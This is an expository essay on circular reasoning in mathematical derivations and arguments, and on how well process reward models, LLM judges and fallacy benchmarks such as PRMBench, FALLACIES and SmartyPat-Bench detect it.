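This solver has shown that if x = 3, then 3x + 2 = 11. The problem asked for the converse, that if 3x + 2 = 11, then x = 3. The difference is easy to overlook because both statements are true. It is clearer with x² = 9, where the same argument, "Let x = 3. Then x² = 9, as required. Therefore x = 3", misses the solution x = −3.

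Guessing an answer and checking it is enough when the problem asks only for some number that works. It is also enough here if the solver adds that a linear equation of this kind has exactly one solution. Without that statement, only the first line supports the last line.

A critic that checks for proof should accept the solution with 6x = 18 and reject the one that starts from x = 3, which assumes the answer. Because the solution that assumes the answer is shorter, a critic that rewards brevity would do nearly the opposite.

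### What the printed examples contain

Song and colleagues print one circular-logic case in full. The problem gives x² − x − 1 = 0 and asks for the value of x³ − 2x + 1. In the original solution, the solver replaces x² with x + 1 wherever it appears and arrives at 2. GPT-4o's altered version starts in the same way, but then continues roughly as follows:

> Assume that x³ − 2x + 1 = 2.
> Then x · x² − 2x + 1 = 2, and since x² = x + 1, we have x(x + 1) − 2x + 1 = 2.
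> Simplifying confirms the assumption, so the value is 2.

The solver assumed the value 2 without having found it, so the step begs the question rather than returning to an established result. GPT-4o's explanation similarly describes the fault as assuming the result before deriving it.

The altered solution is also close to being sound, and like the backward proof of the inequality of means, it is missing only a line. Multiplying out x(x + 1) − 2x + 1 gives x² − x + 1, which equals 2 because x² − x = 1 is given. Writing out this calculation would make the solution a proof and the assumption at the start a harmless guess. The solution includes only the claim that "simplifying" confirms the assumption, so a generous critic might pass it.

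The examples of plain redundancy, on the other hand, are loops. In one, the solver goes back to the equation x² − x − 1 = 0 to verify that x² = x + 1, which an earlier step had already used. In another, the solver computes 1.50/1200 = 0.00125 twice in consecutive steps. Both solvers return to something they had already established, as the formula for circular logic describes.

A single case can't show how the other 757 divide, but there are reasons to think it isn't unusual. The arrow notation is ambiguous. The volunteers who checked the data worked from a slightly different formula, S → A → B → S, which doesn't specify whether S had any support at the start. The formula fits a redundant loop if S had support and an argument that begs the question if it didn't, so a volunteer who applied it carefully would have accepted both kinds of case.

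GPT-4o's instructions may also have encouraged it to assume the answer. The paper prints the prompt for the redundancy category, which asks for reasoning that "appears plausible but is incorrect". This is an odd request, since redundant reasoning is correct by definition. If the prompt for circular logic has the same wording, GPT-4o had to write reasoning that was both circular and incorrect, and assuming the answer is a natural way to do that.

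Solution lengths support the same conclusion. Inserting a loop makes a solution longer, and the plain redundancy cases are the longest in the benchmark, averaging 15.3 steps, but the circular-logic cases are the shortest, averaging 10.3. In the printed case, GPT-4o shortened a 21-step solution to 12 steps by replacing the real derivation with the assumption. It may have done this often, though the original solutions in this category may also have been shorter.

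The category therefore probably contains both redundant loops and assumed conclusions, in unknown proportions. Most cases should be loops, given the category's definition, but confirming this requires reading them.

### Scores in early 2025

In PRMBench, a critic scores every step, and each step is classified as sound or flawed by comparing its score to a threshold. LLM judges were prompted to score each step separately for validity and redundancy, and to "evaluate each step independently". This instruction is unhelpful for detecting circular reasoning, because whether a step is circular depends on the other steps.

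Song and colleagues summarise the verdicts in a number they call the PRMScore:

PRMScore = w₁ × F1(flawed) + w₂ × F1(sound)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For flawed steps, precision is the share of the critic's rejections that are right, and recall is the share of flawed steps that the critic rejects. For sound steps, the same definitions apply to acceptances. Song and colleagues say they chose the weights to separate the models as widely as possible, and the published figures fit a weight of one half for each F1 score. For example, in the circular-logic category, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B has an F1 of 33.1 on flawed steps and 84.5 on sound ones, which average to its PRMScore of 58.8.

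About 73% of the steps in this category are sound, so a critic that accepts every step would have an accuracy of about 73% without detecting any errors. By the formula, its PRMScore would be about 42, while a critic that judged each step by coin toss would get about 47.

Models did poorly on circular logic. The 14 open PRMs averaged 52.9, and open language models prompted as judges averaged 50.1. Four proprietary models averaged 62.0, with Gemini 2.0 Thinking the best at 63.8. Humans scored 81.7, but this figure is rough. Three volunteers each judged three of the nine sets of 50 cases, so the human score for circular logic apparently comes from one person's verdicts on 50 solutions.

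The following results from Song and colleagues show large differences in how critics behave that the PRMScore hides. The last column gives each critic's result in the plain redundancy category.

| Critic | PRMScore, circular logic | Flawed steps rejected | Sound steps accepted | Flawed steps rejected, plain redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 55.1 | 16.3% | 96.1% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 58.8 | 22.8% | 94.3% | 5.4% |
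| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 50.3 | 58.6% | 49.9% | 43.7% |
| ReasonEval-34B | 48.1 | 16.0% | 81.9% | 25.3% |
| GPT-4o | 62.4 | 66.2% | 65.4% | 70.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 63.8 | 44.0% | 82.8% | 47.1% |

The two Qwen PRMs from Zhang and colleagues accept nearly every step. GPT-4o rejects two thirds of the flawed steps but also a third of the sound ones. Its PRMScore is less than four points above that of the larger Qwen model, although the two make opposite kinds of mistake.

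In the circular-logic cases, the first flawed step comes at step 4.9 on average, earlier than in any other category. This may also lower the scores of PRMs such as Math-Shepherd and ReasonEval-7B, which Song and colleagues found do better on errors that come later in a solution.

Song and colleagues made further cases in the same way for physics, chemistry and biology. In these subjects, the open PRMs averaged between 46 and 47 on circular logic, and the larger Qwen model scored between 50.6 and 56.2.

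The paper gives conflicting circular logic scores for two PRMs from the company Skywork. In the main table, the 1.5B and 7B versions score 56.4 and 62.8, and the 7B version is the best of the open PRMs. In the appendix, they score 35.8 and 41.2, which lowers the average for open PRMs from 52.9 to 49.9.

The main table is probably the correct one. The appendix gives the 7B model the same overall score as the main table, 65.1, but its pages on several categories still have much lower figures. The PRMBench project's public leaderboard also has the lower figures, with an overall score of 36.2. *MedPRMBench* (2026) reports an independent rerun of the 7B model that also scored 65.1. The most likely explanation is that Song and colleagues evaluated the Skywork models a second time and didn't update every page.

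In the old figures, the 7B model accepted only 30.9% of sound steps, so the first evaluation may have used an unsuitable threshold. The appendix's rates for flawed and sound steps also come from that evaluation, so they can't explain why the model did so well in the main table.

### What a low score means

A PRM that scores correctness should accept every line of the solution that goes from 3x = 9 to 6x = 18 and back. But PRMBench labels the detour as flawed, so each line of it that the PRM accepts counts as a mistake. The PRM may have learned to accept such lines if its developers counted PRM800K's neutral steps as positive.

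So a low score on redundant loops shows only that the PRM accepts needless steps, which don't make a derivation unsound. A low score on cases like the printed one, where the solver assumes the value 2, would be much more serious, because the PRM would be accepting derivations that don't establish their conclusions. A PRMScore for the whole category doesn't distinguish these two failings. A high score is just as hard to interpret, because a critic could get one by flagging every repeated line.

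The same problem arises outside the simplicity group. Song and colleagues give an example from the "empirical soundness" category, which is meant for steps that contradict established facts. The solver needs the product of the squared sines of π/8 and 3π/8, and wastes several steps on the formula for the sum of two sines. The step that quotes this formula is labeled flawed, even though the formula is correct. A Gemini model gave the step full marks, which the benchmark counted as an error.

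At the end of that case, having got nowhere with the formula, the solver states the right answer, 1/8, without deriving it. ReasonEval-7B gave this step 6.3 out of 100, and the Gemini model gave it the lowest possible score. Both critics therefore rejected a true statement that had no support. This shows that critics can sometimes do what a check for begging the question requires, though it is only one example, and an easy one, since the solver had just said that the detour was no help.

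Whether it matters that a PRM accepts flawed steps depends on what the flaw is. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, argue that wrongly accepting a step is worse than wrongly rejecting one. Suppose a model writes many solutions to a problem, a fraction p of which are good, and a critic picks one from those it accepts. If the critic accepts every good solution and a fraction α of the bad ones, then as the number of solutions grows, the chance that its pick is good tends to

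p / (p + (1 − p)α).

With p = 0.5 and α = 0.8, this is about 56%, and writing more solutions won't raise it. If the critic rejects some good solutions but never accepts a bad one, the chance approaches 100% with more solutions, because the critic will eventually accept a good one.

The limit is a real problem if "bad" means circular, since 44% of the chosen solutions would then prove nothing. If "bad" means containing a redundant loop, the chosen solutions are all sound, though some are too long.

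### Newer PRMs

Agrawal and colleagues report the largest improvement in this category. They retrained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with their method, PRISM, and its circular-logic score rose from 55.0 to 66.0. Part of PRISM resembles training a critic to notice when a derivation assumes its answer.

Instead of training the PRM on single labelled steps, Agrawal and colleagues trained it on pairs. Both steps in a pair follow the same problem and the same earlier steps, but one is a correct continuation and the other is not. If the PRM gives them the scores r⁺ and r⁻, the loss is

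−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the gap between the scores grows, so the PRM learns to rank the correct step higher.

Some of the incorrect steps are errors that annotators marked in PRM800K. The others are correct steps that Agrawal and colleagues took from later in the same solution and placed before the steps that justify them. In their example, a solver writes down the root of a quadratic equation before doing the simplifications that lead to it. The root is right, but the PRM learns to score it below the proper next step. A critic of circular derivations needs to learn something very similar, that a true statement can be unacceptable because its support has not yet appeared.

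The results do not show that this lesson caused the improvement. Agrawal and colleagues presented the pairs in rounds, from easy to hard. After three rounds, the circular-logic score was 63.2 with about 12,000 pairs and no moved steps, and 63.7 with 132,000 pairs that included moved steps, so the moved steps and the extra data together added half a point. After a fourth round with the larger set, the score was 66.0.

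The retrained PRM had also become stricter in general. Over the whole benchmark, it accepted 47.1% of the flawed steps, down from 69.3%, but also only 87.3% of the sound ones, down from about 95.4%. Greater strictness helps most where flawed steps are common, and they make up a larger share of the circular-logic cases than of any other category. The score for plain redundancy rose much less, from 49.1 to 53.5. We can't determine from a category score whether the retrained PRM rejects the assumption in the printed case about x³ − 2x + 1.

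Other recent PRMs have not made much progress on this category. *MedPRMBench* trained a PRM for medical reasoning and also tested it on PRMBench, where it scored 55.6 on circular logic, its lowest score except for redundancy (52.8). *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) compares a new way of labelling steps with Monte Carlo labels. With a small Qwen model as the labeller, the new labels raised the overall PRMBench score from a very low 16.2 to 51.8. The overall score averages many kinds of error, so this gain doesn't show progress on circular reasoning.

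The category's name is likely to be misread. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) says the category measures a PRM's ability to "detect circular reasoning", and *MedPRMBench* calls it "circularity". Both descriptions are fair, since Song and colleagues use almost the same words before giving their narrower definition. But a reader who sees only the short description will naturally think the category tests whether a PRM can detect arguments that assume their conclusions. A score of 55.6 would then seem to show that PRMs can barely tell a proof from a circular argument, which the data can't support.

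### A benchmark made only of loops

Lee and Yu (2026), in *Valid ≠ Necessary*, also use the term "circular reasoning", but their meaning is much clearer. Their benchmark, RIV-GSM8K, tests whether critics notice steps that are true but unnecessary. To build it, Lee and Yu inserted five kinds of padding, such as duplicated steps, paraphrases and irrelevant remarks, into solutions to GSM8K's grade-school problems. The 1,494 solutions with circular padding contain 3,955 inserted steps.

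GPT-4o wrote the circular steps, following instructions to take a number that the solution had already established, perform operations that lead back to it, and leave the answer and the necessary reasoning unchanged. In one example, the original solution finds that ten adult tickets at $8 each cost $80. The inserted steps divide 80 by 10 to get 8, multiply 8 by 10 to get 80, and then double 80 and halve the result. Lee and Yu checked 30 of the circular cases by hand and found that all 30 were as intended.

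These are redundant loops, so a critic that checks for soundness should keep them, and most PRMs did. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B kept 86% of the inserted steps and the 72B version kept 87%. ThinkPRM-14B, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, kept 91%. ReasonEval, which scores redundancy separately, kept 48% in its 7B version and 38% in its 34B version.

Lee and Yu call this a "blind spot", which is reasonable because their purpose is to make solutions shorter. But keeping the steps is right for someone who wants to know whether a derivation proves its conclusion. Some of the steps are even useful checks. For example, dividing 80 by 10 to see whether the result is 8 would expose a mistake in the multiplication.

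The results also help interpret PRMBench. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B rejects 16.3% of the flawed steps in PRMBench's circular-logic category and 3.5% of those in its redundancy category. In RIV-GSM8K, where the loops are harmless, the same PRM rejects 13.9% of the circular steps and 3.2% of the duplicated ones. It seems to reject circular-looking text somewhat more than simple repetition, whether or not anything is wrong, so the gap in PRMBench is not good evidence that the circular-logic cases contain real errors.

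ReasonEval-34B's results suggest the opposite. It rejects 62% of the circular steps in RIV-GSM8K but only 16.0% of the flawed steps in PRMBench's circular-logic category. We would expect this gap if many of the PRMBench cases were not loops. But the problems in PRMBench are harder, and the two studies may have used ReasonEval's redundancy score differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Lee and Yu propose a measure called CAID, which looks at how similar a step is to the one before, how closely it relates to the question, how much information it carries for its length, and how much it changes a numerical representation of the text so far. It does not try to judge correctness. Steps that score poorly are candidates for deletion or merging. CAID kept 1.9% of the circular steps, but only 48% of the original steps in the same solutions. Lee and Yu say that nearly all the original steps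 it flagged were for merging, not deletion. In a separate test on GSM8K, deleting the steps that changed this representation least lowered accuracy from 82.0% to 76.7%, so some steps that seem to add nothing are needed.

A measure of this kind would probably not help against begging the question. In the solution that begins "Let x = 3", the first line is short, relevant and new, so it should score well on all four criteria. The last line, "Therefore x = 3", repeats the first and is more likely to be removed. Removing it would leave the unsupported assumption in place and take away the clearest sign that the reasoning was circular.

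### How a benchmark could label assumed conclusions

Other step-level benchmarks classify errors differently. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes Socratic-PRMBench, which sorts nearly 3,000 flawed solutions into six error patterns to compare critics across styles of reasoning.

PRMBench's "prerequisite sensitivity" category may be closer to begging the question than its circular logic category is. It covers solutions that lack a critical premise, assumption or condition. The student who writes "let L be the limit" without proving that a limit exists would fit this description. Open PRMs averaged 54.4 in this category and proprietary models 61.6, so it is about as hard as circular logic. But the example Song and colleagues give is a forgotten restriction on x, which isn't circular, so a poor score in this category doesn't specifically show that a model misses assumed conclusions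 either.

One remedy Song and colleagues suggest for the weaknesses they found is to reduce the proportion of neutral steps in a PRM's training data, so that the PRM is trained less often to accept steps that make no progress. This might well make PRMs more likely to reject redundant loops, but it is hard to see how it would help with "Let x = 3", which reaches the answer in a single line.

They also propose using the PRMBench method to produce examples with labelled error types, then training PRMs on the contrast between good and bad versions. Agrawal and colleagues' results suggest that contrastive training is worth trying, though they used different data. For circular derivations, the outcome would depend heavily on the choice of pairs. If GPT-4o produces both loops and assumed conclusions under one label, a PRM will learn to penalise both, and may learn mainly to penalise repetition because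 it is easier to recognise.

Better pairs would differ only in whether a premise has independent support. In a pair based on the printed case, one solution would assume that x³ − 2x + 1 = 2 and say that simplifying confirms it. The other would begin with the same guess but carry out the simplification, from x(x + 1) − 2x + 1 to x² − x + 1 and then to 2. Both would reach the same answer in nearly the same wording and return to their opening statement. A critic that accepted only the second would have to be checking where the support comes from, since it couldn't distinguish the two by the truth of their statements or the amount of repetition.

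## Can language models recognise circular arguments in fallacy datasets?

PRMBench's circular-logic category mixes redundant loops with assumed conclusions. Datasets of logical fallacies mostly avoid this mixing, because the people who compile them count an argument as circular only if it relies on its own conclusion. Each item is an argument in ordinary language, usually one or two sentences long. Researchers use the items to test detection, in which a model judges whether an argument is fallacious, and naming, in which it chooses the type of fallacy from a list. A model can be good at one task and bad at the other, since it may detect a flaw without identifying its type, or name fallacies accurately but also apply the labels to sound arguments.

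### Four datasets and their circular items

Much of this work starts from LOGIC, a dataset that Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2022. *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* (Lalwani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes it as 2,449 examples of common fallacies, mostly from quiz websites, labelled with thirteen types. One type is the "circular claim", as in "We know God exists because he made everything", where the premise assumes that God exists. Every argument in LOGIC is fallacious, so testing detection requires sound arguments from elsewhere.

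In *MAFALDA*, Helwe, Calamai and colleagues (2023) combined texts from LOGIC and three other collections and relabelled 200 of them from scratch, which took about 130 hours. They merged begging the question and circular reasoning into one type, with the template "C because of P. P because of C" or "C because C". Eleven passages have this label. To illustrate it, they give "The best smartphone is the iPhone because Apple creates the best products", and explain that the claim about Apple rests in turn on the claim about the iPhone. But the sentence doesn't imply this second step, which they added themselves. Someone who had compared products from many companies could use the same sentence to argue from a general claim to a particular case, as in Mill's example about Socrates.

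*A Closer Look at the Self-Verification Abilities of Large Language Models* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces FALLACIES, a more uniform dataset that covers 232 types of fallacy, with ten fallacious and ten correct arguments for each, or 4,640 arguments. GPT-4 drafted the fallacious arguments from textbook definitions. Graduate students corrected the drafts, then made a sound version of each with as few changes as possible. Every item has the form "Since [premise] and [premise], therefore [conclusion]". The dataset has separate types for begging the question, where a premise assumes the conclusion, and circular reasoning, where the premises and the conclusion support each other. This distinction is close to the one between begging the question and a support cycle, but a support cycle normally takes at least two steps, and every item in FALLACIES is a single inference.

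SmartyPat-Bench is a newer dataset, introduced in *Socrates or Smartypants* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2025). Xu and colleagues thought LOGIC's items were too easy, so they turned to a Reddit forum where people post deliberately silly science questions. They chose 502 of its 2,500 most popular posts, sorted the errors into fourteen types, and rewrote the questions as statements such as "Since p, therefore q". Their example of begging the question is "If people hate spoilers, then why did Snape kill Dumbledore?" This is an odd choice, because the joke is that the question gives away the plot of a Harry Potter novel, and it is hard to find a claim in it that supports itself.

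Some fallacy types were rare on Reddit, so Xu and colleagues also generated 20 items for each of eleven types, using rules in Prolog, a programming language for logical inference. Under their rule, an argument A for a claim X begs the question if A amounts to saying E, and E relies on X. In their example, X is that the Bible is true, A is that the Bible is the word of God, and E is that the Bible says God exists. The rule describes a dependency, which a critic of derivations would need to find, rather than a repetition. But Prolog only matches the pattern. The difficult judgement is which statement relies on which, and Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, supplied those facts for the new items.

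### Scores for the circular class

The clearest figures for circular reasoning come from SmartyPat-Bench. Xu and colleagues gave nine models the definitions of the fourteen fallacy types and asked them to list every type that applied to a sentence. The table shows how often a model's list included the right label. The averages cover the eleven types in the generated set.

| Model | Begging the question, Reddit | Begging the question, generated | Average of 11 types, Reddit | Average of 11 types, generated |
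|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 100% | 41% | 87% |
| o3-mini | 43% | 100% | 38% | 75% |
| Claude 3.5 | 71% | 95% | 39% | 57% |
| Claude 3.7 | 57% | 100% | 45% | 79% |
| Claude 3.7, extended thinking | 57% | 75% | 52% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 71% | 100% | 49% | 80% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 43% | 100% | 47% | 75% |
| Grok-2 | 43% | 100% | 37% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71% | 95% | 45% | 60% |

Begging the question seems to be one of the easier types of fallacy for models to recognise. In each set, eight of the nine models did better on it than on the average type. Across both sets, the models averaged 78% on it, compared with 87% on false cause and 8% on contextomy (quoting someone out of context).

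We can't rank the models by their Reddit scores, though. The scores are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven posts have the label. If so, GPT-4o got just three more posts right than o3-mini. The generated items were much easier, with a mean score of 96%, compared with 60% for the Reddit posts. Oddly, Claude 3.7 with extended thinking scored lowest on the generated items, even though it wrote them.

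A model could also score 100% on this measure by listing all fourteen types for every post. No model did this, but Claude 3.7 with extended thinking listed 1,836 types for the 502 posts, or between three and four each on average, while o3-mini listed 1,139.

Hong and colleagues give results for FALLACIES by category. Begging the question and circular reasoning belong to "inappropriate presumption", along with 52 other types. GPT-4 judged 85.2% of the arguments in this category correctly, slightly below its overall 87.7%, and named the right type for 27.8% of the fallacious ones. Guessing would give 50% for detection and 0.4% for naming. These averages are almost useless for circular arguments, because the two types account for only 40 of the category's 1,080 arguments. A model could get all 40 wrong and still score 96% for detection. The naming task is also stricter than it needs to be, because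 a model that answers "circular reasoning" for an argument that begs the question gets no credit.

In MAFALDA, GPT-3.5 applied the circular label to 8 passages and the reference labels have 11, but these counts don't show how many of the 8 were right. Falcon 7B, a weaker model, applied it to 132. People also found the label hard to apply. Helwe and colleagues asked four volunteers to annotate 20 of the texts, which contain one circular passage according to the reference labels. Two volunteers marked two passages each as circular, and the other two marked none. At naming fallacies of all types, the volunteers averaged an F1 of only 0.186, and GPT-3.5 scored 0.034 on the same texts.

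The LOGIC results are overall scores for thirteen fallacy types. Jeong, Jang and Park (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners*, found that GPT-4 named the right type for 40% of items when asked directly, and for 49% when the prompt included questions about counterarguments, explanations and the speaker's goal. RoBERTa, a far smaller model, reached 80% after they trained it on LOGIC's labels together with questions of this kind. A small model probably does this well by learning which wordings go with which labels, and for a circular claim that wording may simply be a repeated phrase.

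The newest models in these studies date from early 2025. Current models are far more capable and would probably recognise the seven Reddit posts as circular more reliably, but it is less clear that they would raise fewer false alarms.

### False alarms

To test detection, Xu and colleagues mixed the fallacious items with 502 sound sentences from web pages. All nine models caught nearly every fallacy but also flagged many of the sound sentences. Claude 3.7, for example, flagged the advice that beginners should start with a flat board as too general.

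Xu and colleagues conclude that stronger models tend to over-analyse. Grok-2 and DeepSeek V3, which answer directly, had the highest F1 scores for detection. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, generally raised more false alarms, although one of them, o3-mini, had the third-highest F1 score, about 5% behind the leader.

The prompt may partly explain this, because its instructions included the words "Given sentences with logical errors, reflect on them" and only later asked whether the sentence contained an error. A model that took those words literally would look for a fault in every sentence. Hong and colleagues asked a more neutral question, whether a reasoning step was correct. When they told the models to act as detectors of logical fallacies, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 55.4%, while GPT-4's fell only from 87.7% to 86.6%. That prompt also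 reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no", which may have contributed to GPT-3.5's larger drop.

Reasoning models did better at naming fallacies. Xu and colleagues compared the models using a score that penalises wrong labels. The label in position i of a model's list adds 1/i to the score if it is right and subtracts 1/i if it is wrong. If the only correct label for an item is begging the question, a model that gives just that label scores 1, while a model that lists begging the question, false premise and equivocation, in that order, scores 1 − 1/2 − 1/3, or 1/6.

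o3-mini did best on this score, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 beat its non-reasoning counterpart V3. But the score favours short lists, and o3-mini's were the shortest, so some of its lead probably comes from giving fewer labels. It labelled only three of the seven question-begging Reddit posts correctly, half as many as GPT-4o.

False alarms would matter more for a critic of real derivations than they do in a benchmark where half the items are fallacious. Suppose a critic catches 95% of circular derivations and wrongly flags 30% of sound ones. If half the derivations were circular, 76% of its objections would be correct. If only one in fifty were circular, about 6% would be correct, and users would soon learn to ignore it. These rates are invented, but the SmartyPat-Bench results also describe a critic that catches nearly all fallacies and flags many sound arguments.

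### Why a logic solver accepts "P, therefore P"

Lalwani and colleagues use a logic solver instead of a language model to decide whether an argument is a fallacy. Their system, NL2FOL, translates the argument into first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for "and", "not", "implies", "all" and "some". A language model splits the argument into premises and conclusion, and picks out the things and properties they mention. Another model looks for background facts that connect the properties, such as that anyone who loves cheese likes cheese. The language model then combines everything into one formula of the form "the premises imply the conclusion". The solver searches for a situation in which the formula is false. If it finds one, the system reports a fallacy and gives that situation as a counterexample.

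In their example, someone meets a tall man who loves cheese and concludes that all tall people like cheese. The solver can find a counterexample in which John and Jane are both tall but only John likes cheese, so the argument is invalid.

Now take the argument "97 is prime, therefore 97 is prime." If P stands for "97 is prime", the formula is

P ⇒ P.

This could be false only if P were both true and false. The solver finds no such situation, so the system accepts the argument, as must any test that checks only validity.

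LOGIC's item about God leads to a stranger result. We can translate it by hand, writing Made(g) for the premise that God made everything and Exists(g) for the conclusion. With the background fact that any maker exists, the formula is

(Made(g) ∧ ∀x(Made(x) ⇒ Exists(x))) ⇒ Exists(g).

This formula can't be false, so the system would accept the argument. If the translation leaves out the background fact, the formula becomes Made(g) ⇒ Exists(g). The solver then finds a "counterexample" in which God made everything but does not exist, and the system reports a fallacy. That verdict would be right, but only because the translation was incomplete, which has nothing to do with circularity.

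With GPT-4o as the language model, the system detected 82% of the fallacies in a test on LOGIC and had an overall accuracy of 78%. These figures combine all fallacy types, so they don't show how well it detected circular claims. Lalwani and colleagues print sample logical forms for four types, including faulty generalisation and false dilemma, but not for circular claims. If the system did detect circular claims, it probably did so through incomplete translations like the one above.

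GPT-4o did better on LOGIC without the solver, reaching 96% accuracy when it judged each argument directly after seeing a few examples. That score may overstate its ability, because the valid arguments came from another dataset and are about scenes such as a boy jumping on a skateboard, so a model could partly tell them from the fallacies by subject matter. On fallacies from climate news, the solver raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 70% to 80%.

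Helwe and colleagues have a similar problem, though they don't use a solver. They define a fallacy as an argument whose premises do not entail its conclusion, and they put this definition in the models' prompt. "C because C" is not a fallacy under that definition. A model that followed the prompt strictly would accept every circular argument and lose marks for it.

One possible fix is to have the solver also check whether the conclusion implies the premise. This would catch "P, therefore P", but it would also flag "x + 2 = 5, therefore x = 3", which is a good derivation even though each statement implies the other.

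### From two sentences to a long derivation

A model that recognises the circularity in "We know God exists because he made everything" may still miss it in a proof. In the short argument, the premise and the conclusion are next to each other and both are plainly about God. Using L'Hôpital's rule to prove the limit of (sin x)/x at 0 requires the derivative of sin x, which textbooks usually derive from that same limit, but the proof itself usually leaves out that derivation.

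A model can also reject a fallacy item without detecting the fallacy. It may reject the iPhone argument because it rates the claim that the iPhone is the best smartphone as doubtful, not because the argument is circular. This would rarely help it detect circular proofs, since the conclusions of proofs are nearly always true. The matched items in FALLACIES partly control for this problem. In one pair, the conclusion of both arguments is that a store should replace broken stirrups for free. The reason given in the fallacious argument is the owner's miserable ten-mile walk home, and the reason given in the sound one is a warranty. A model that used only the conclusion would give both the same verdict.

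Hong and colleagues classify circular reasoning as an informal fallacy, one that depends more on content than on logical form. Most of the models they tested were better at detecting informal fallacies than formal ones. GPT-3.5, for example, judged 87.9% of the informal items correctly and 74.1% of the formal ones, while GPT-4 did about equally well on both. But circularity in a long derivation depends largely on structure, specifically which steps support which. For weaker models, the score on formal fallacies may therefore be the better guide to how well they would detect it.

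Hong and colleagues point out that errors in checking single steps could accumulate over a long argument. If a critic judges each step correctly 87.7% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will judge all ten steps of a ten-step derivation correctly only about 27% of the time. Even ten correct verdicts might not reveal that a derivation is circular, because each of its steps can be valid.

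MAFALDA provides a little evidence on longer texts. GPT-3.5 judged 81% of the isolated arguments in FALLACIES correctly, but its F1 for detection was 0.627 in MAFALDA, where some of the fallacies are in Reddit threads and political debates. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different measures and prompts, and people also found the MAFALDA texts difficult.

The list of labels also gives the model a hint, because "begging the question" is one of the options. A critic of derivations may receive only a problem and a solution, with no hint to check for circularity. A developer could add a warning to the prompt, but this might cause more false alarms, and explaining the fallacy may not help. When Hong and colleagues gave models the definition of the relevant fallacy before each item, Vicuna-13B's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 64.6%, while GPT-4's was almost unchanged, at 88.0%.

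Derivations should be easier in some ways. The problem usually states at least some of the givens, whereas a reader of the iPhone argument has to guess what the speaker already knows. Mathematical terms have fixed meanings, so it is easier to tell whether two statements are equivalent. And a writer who numbers the steps and cites them has recorded the dependencies that Helwe and colleagues had to supply themselves.

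A researcher could test transfer directly by lengthening one circular argument in stages. Most models would probably catch "√2 is irrational because √2 + 1 is irrational, and √2 + 1 is irrational because √2 is." The researcher could then put sound steps between the two claims, reword one of them, and finally move the reworded claim into a separate lemma. Each version would need a sound counterpart of the same length, with an independent proof that √2 is irrational, so that a model could not succeed by rejecting every long argument. The stage at which a model could no longer tell the circular version from the sound one would show how far its skill with short arguments extends.

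## How often do models write circular proofs, and do AI graders notice?

Most of the circular arguments in the fallacy datasets and in PRMBench were written to be circular. Models also write circular arguments when attempting a real proof, though apparently not often. It is harder to tell whether AI graders notice, because studies of them mostly count all kinds of error together.

### How common circular proofs are

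Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, tested ten models on RFMDataset, a set of 200 proof problems with 52 from junior high school, 88 from senior high school and 60 from undergraduate courses. Each model had one attempt at each problem. An LLM judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed or failed every proof and marked which of ten types of error it contained, with an eleventh category for anything else. The best model proved 59.5% of the statements and the worst 14%. The published accuracies imply that the judge failed 1,418 of the 2,000 proofs.

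Circular reasoning, one of the ten types, covers any use of the conclusion, or of something equivalent, as an open or hidden premise. This is close to the definition of begging the question. But the failures of all ten models fell mainly into four other types: logic violations (a step breaks a rule of logic or algebra), hidden assumptions (the writer applies a theorem without establishing its conditions), vague arguments and incomplete proofs. The same four types dominated at every level of difficulty. Guo and colleagues describe the shares of the remaining types, including circular reasoning, as relatively low.

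The true share of circular proofs could be higher than the judge's labels suggest. A proof that assumes its conclusion uses an unsupported premise, so a judge could reasonably label it a hidden assumption or an incomplete proof instead of circular. The judge could mark several error types for one proof but did not have to. Human annotators checked 240 of the answers, and their verdicts agreed closely with the judge's, with a Matthews correlation of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). But they recorded only whether each proof passed or failed. Nobody checked whether the proofs labelled circular were circular, or whether the judge had missed others.

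The pass rate also depends on the judge. Gemini passed 32.5% of the proofs by OpenAI's o3, while DeepSeek-R1 passed 46.5% and ByteDance's Doubao 63.5%. Judges that disagree this much about which proofs are faulty probably also disagree about the type of fault.

In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 245 harder problems, at the level of undergraduate courses and doctoral qualifying exams. Their error categories are broader, with circular arguments counted as "reasoning errors" alongside unjustified leaps, false claims and calculation mistakes. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, failed 94 problems, 26 of them through reasoning errors. The much smaller Intern-S2-Preview-35B failed 177, 81 of them through reasoning errors. Even if every reasoning error were a circular argument, the rate would be only 11% of problems for GPT-5.5 and 33% for the smaller model.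 The real figures must be far lower, unless many circular proofs were classed as "assumption errors", a separate category for unsupported premises that accounts for another 12 of GPT-5.5's failures and 17 of the smaller model's.

### Two proofs by Gemini

Guo and colleagues print two proofs with the label "circular reasoning", both by Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one, the problem is to show that AB + BC > AC in any triangle ABC. Gemini's argument was in essence:

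> The straight line from A to C is the shortest path between them.
> The path through B is a detour, so AB + BC > AC.

Gemini called the first line of its proof a fundamental axiom. According to the comment printed with the proof, the line is a theorem in most axiom systems, and often a consequence of the inequality Gemini was trying to prove. This is a fair objection in a course that follows Euclid, who proves the inequality without mentioning shortest paths. He extends AB beyond B to a point D with BD = BC. Triangle BCD then has equal angles at C and D, so in triangle ACD the angle at C is larger than the angle at D. The longer side is opposite the larger angle, so AD > AC. Since AD = AB + BC, it follows that AB + BC > AC.

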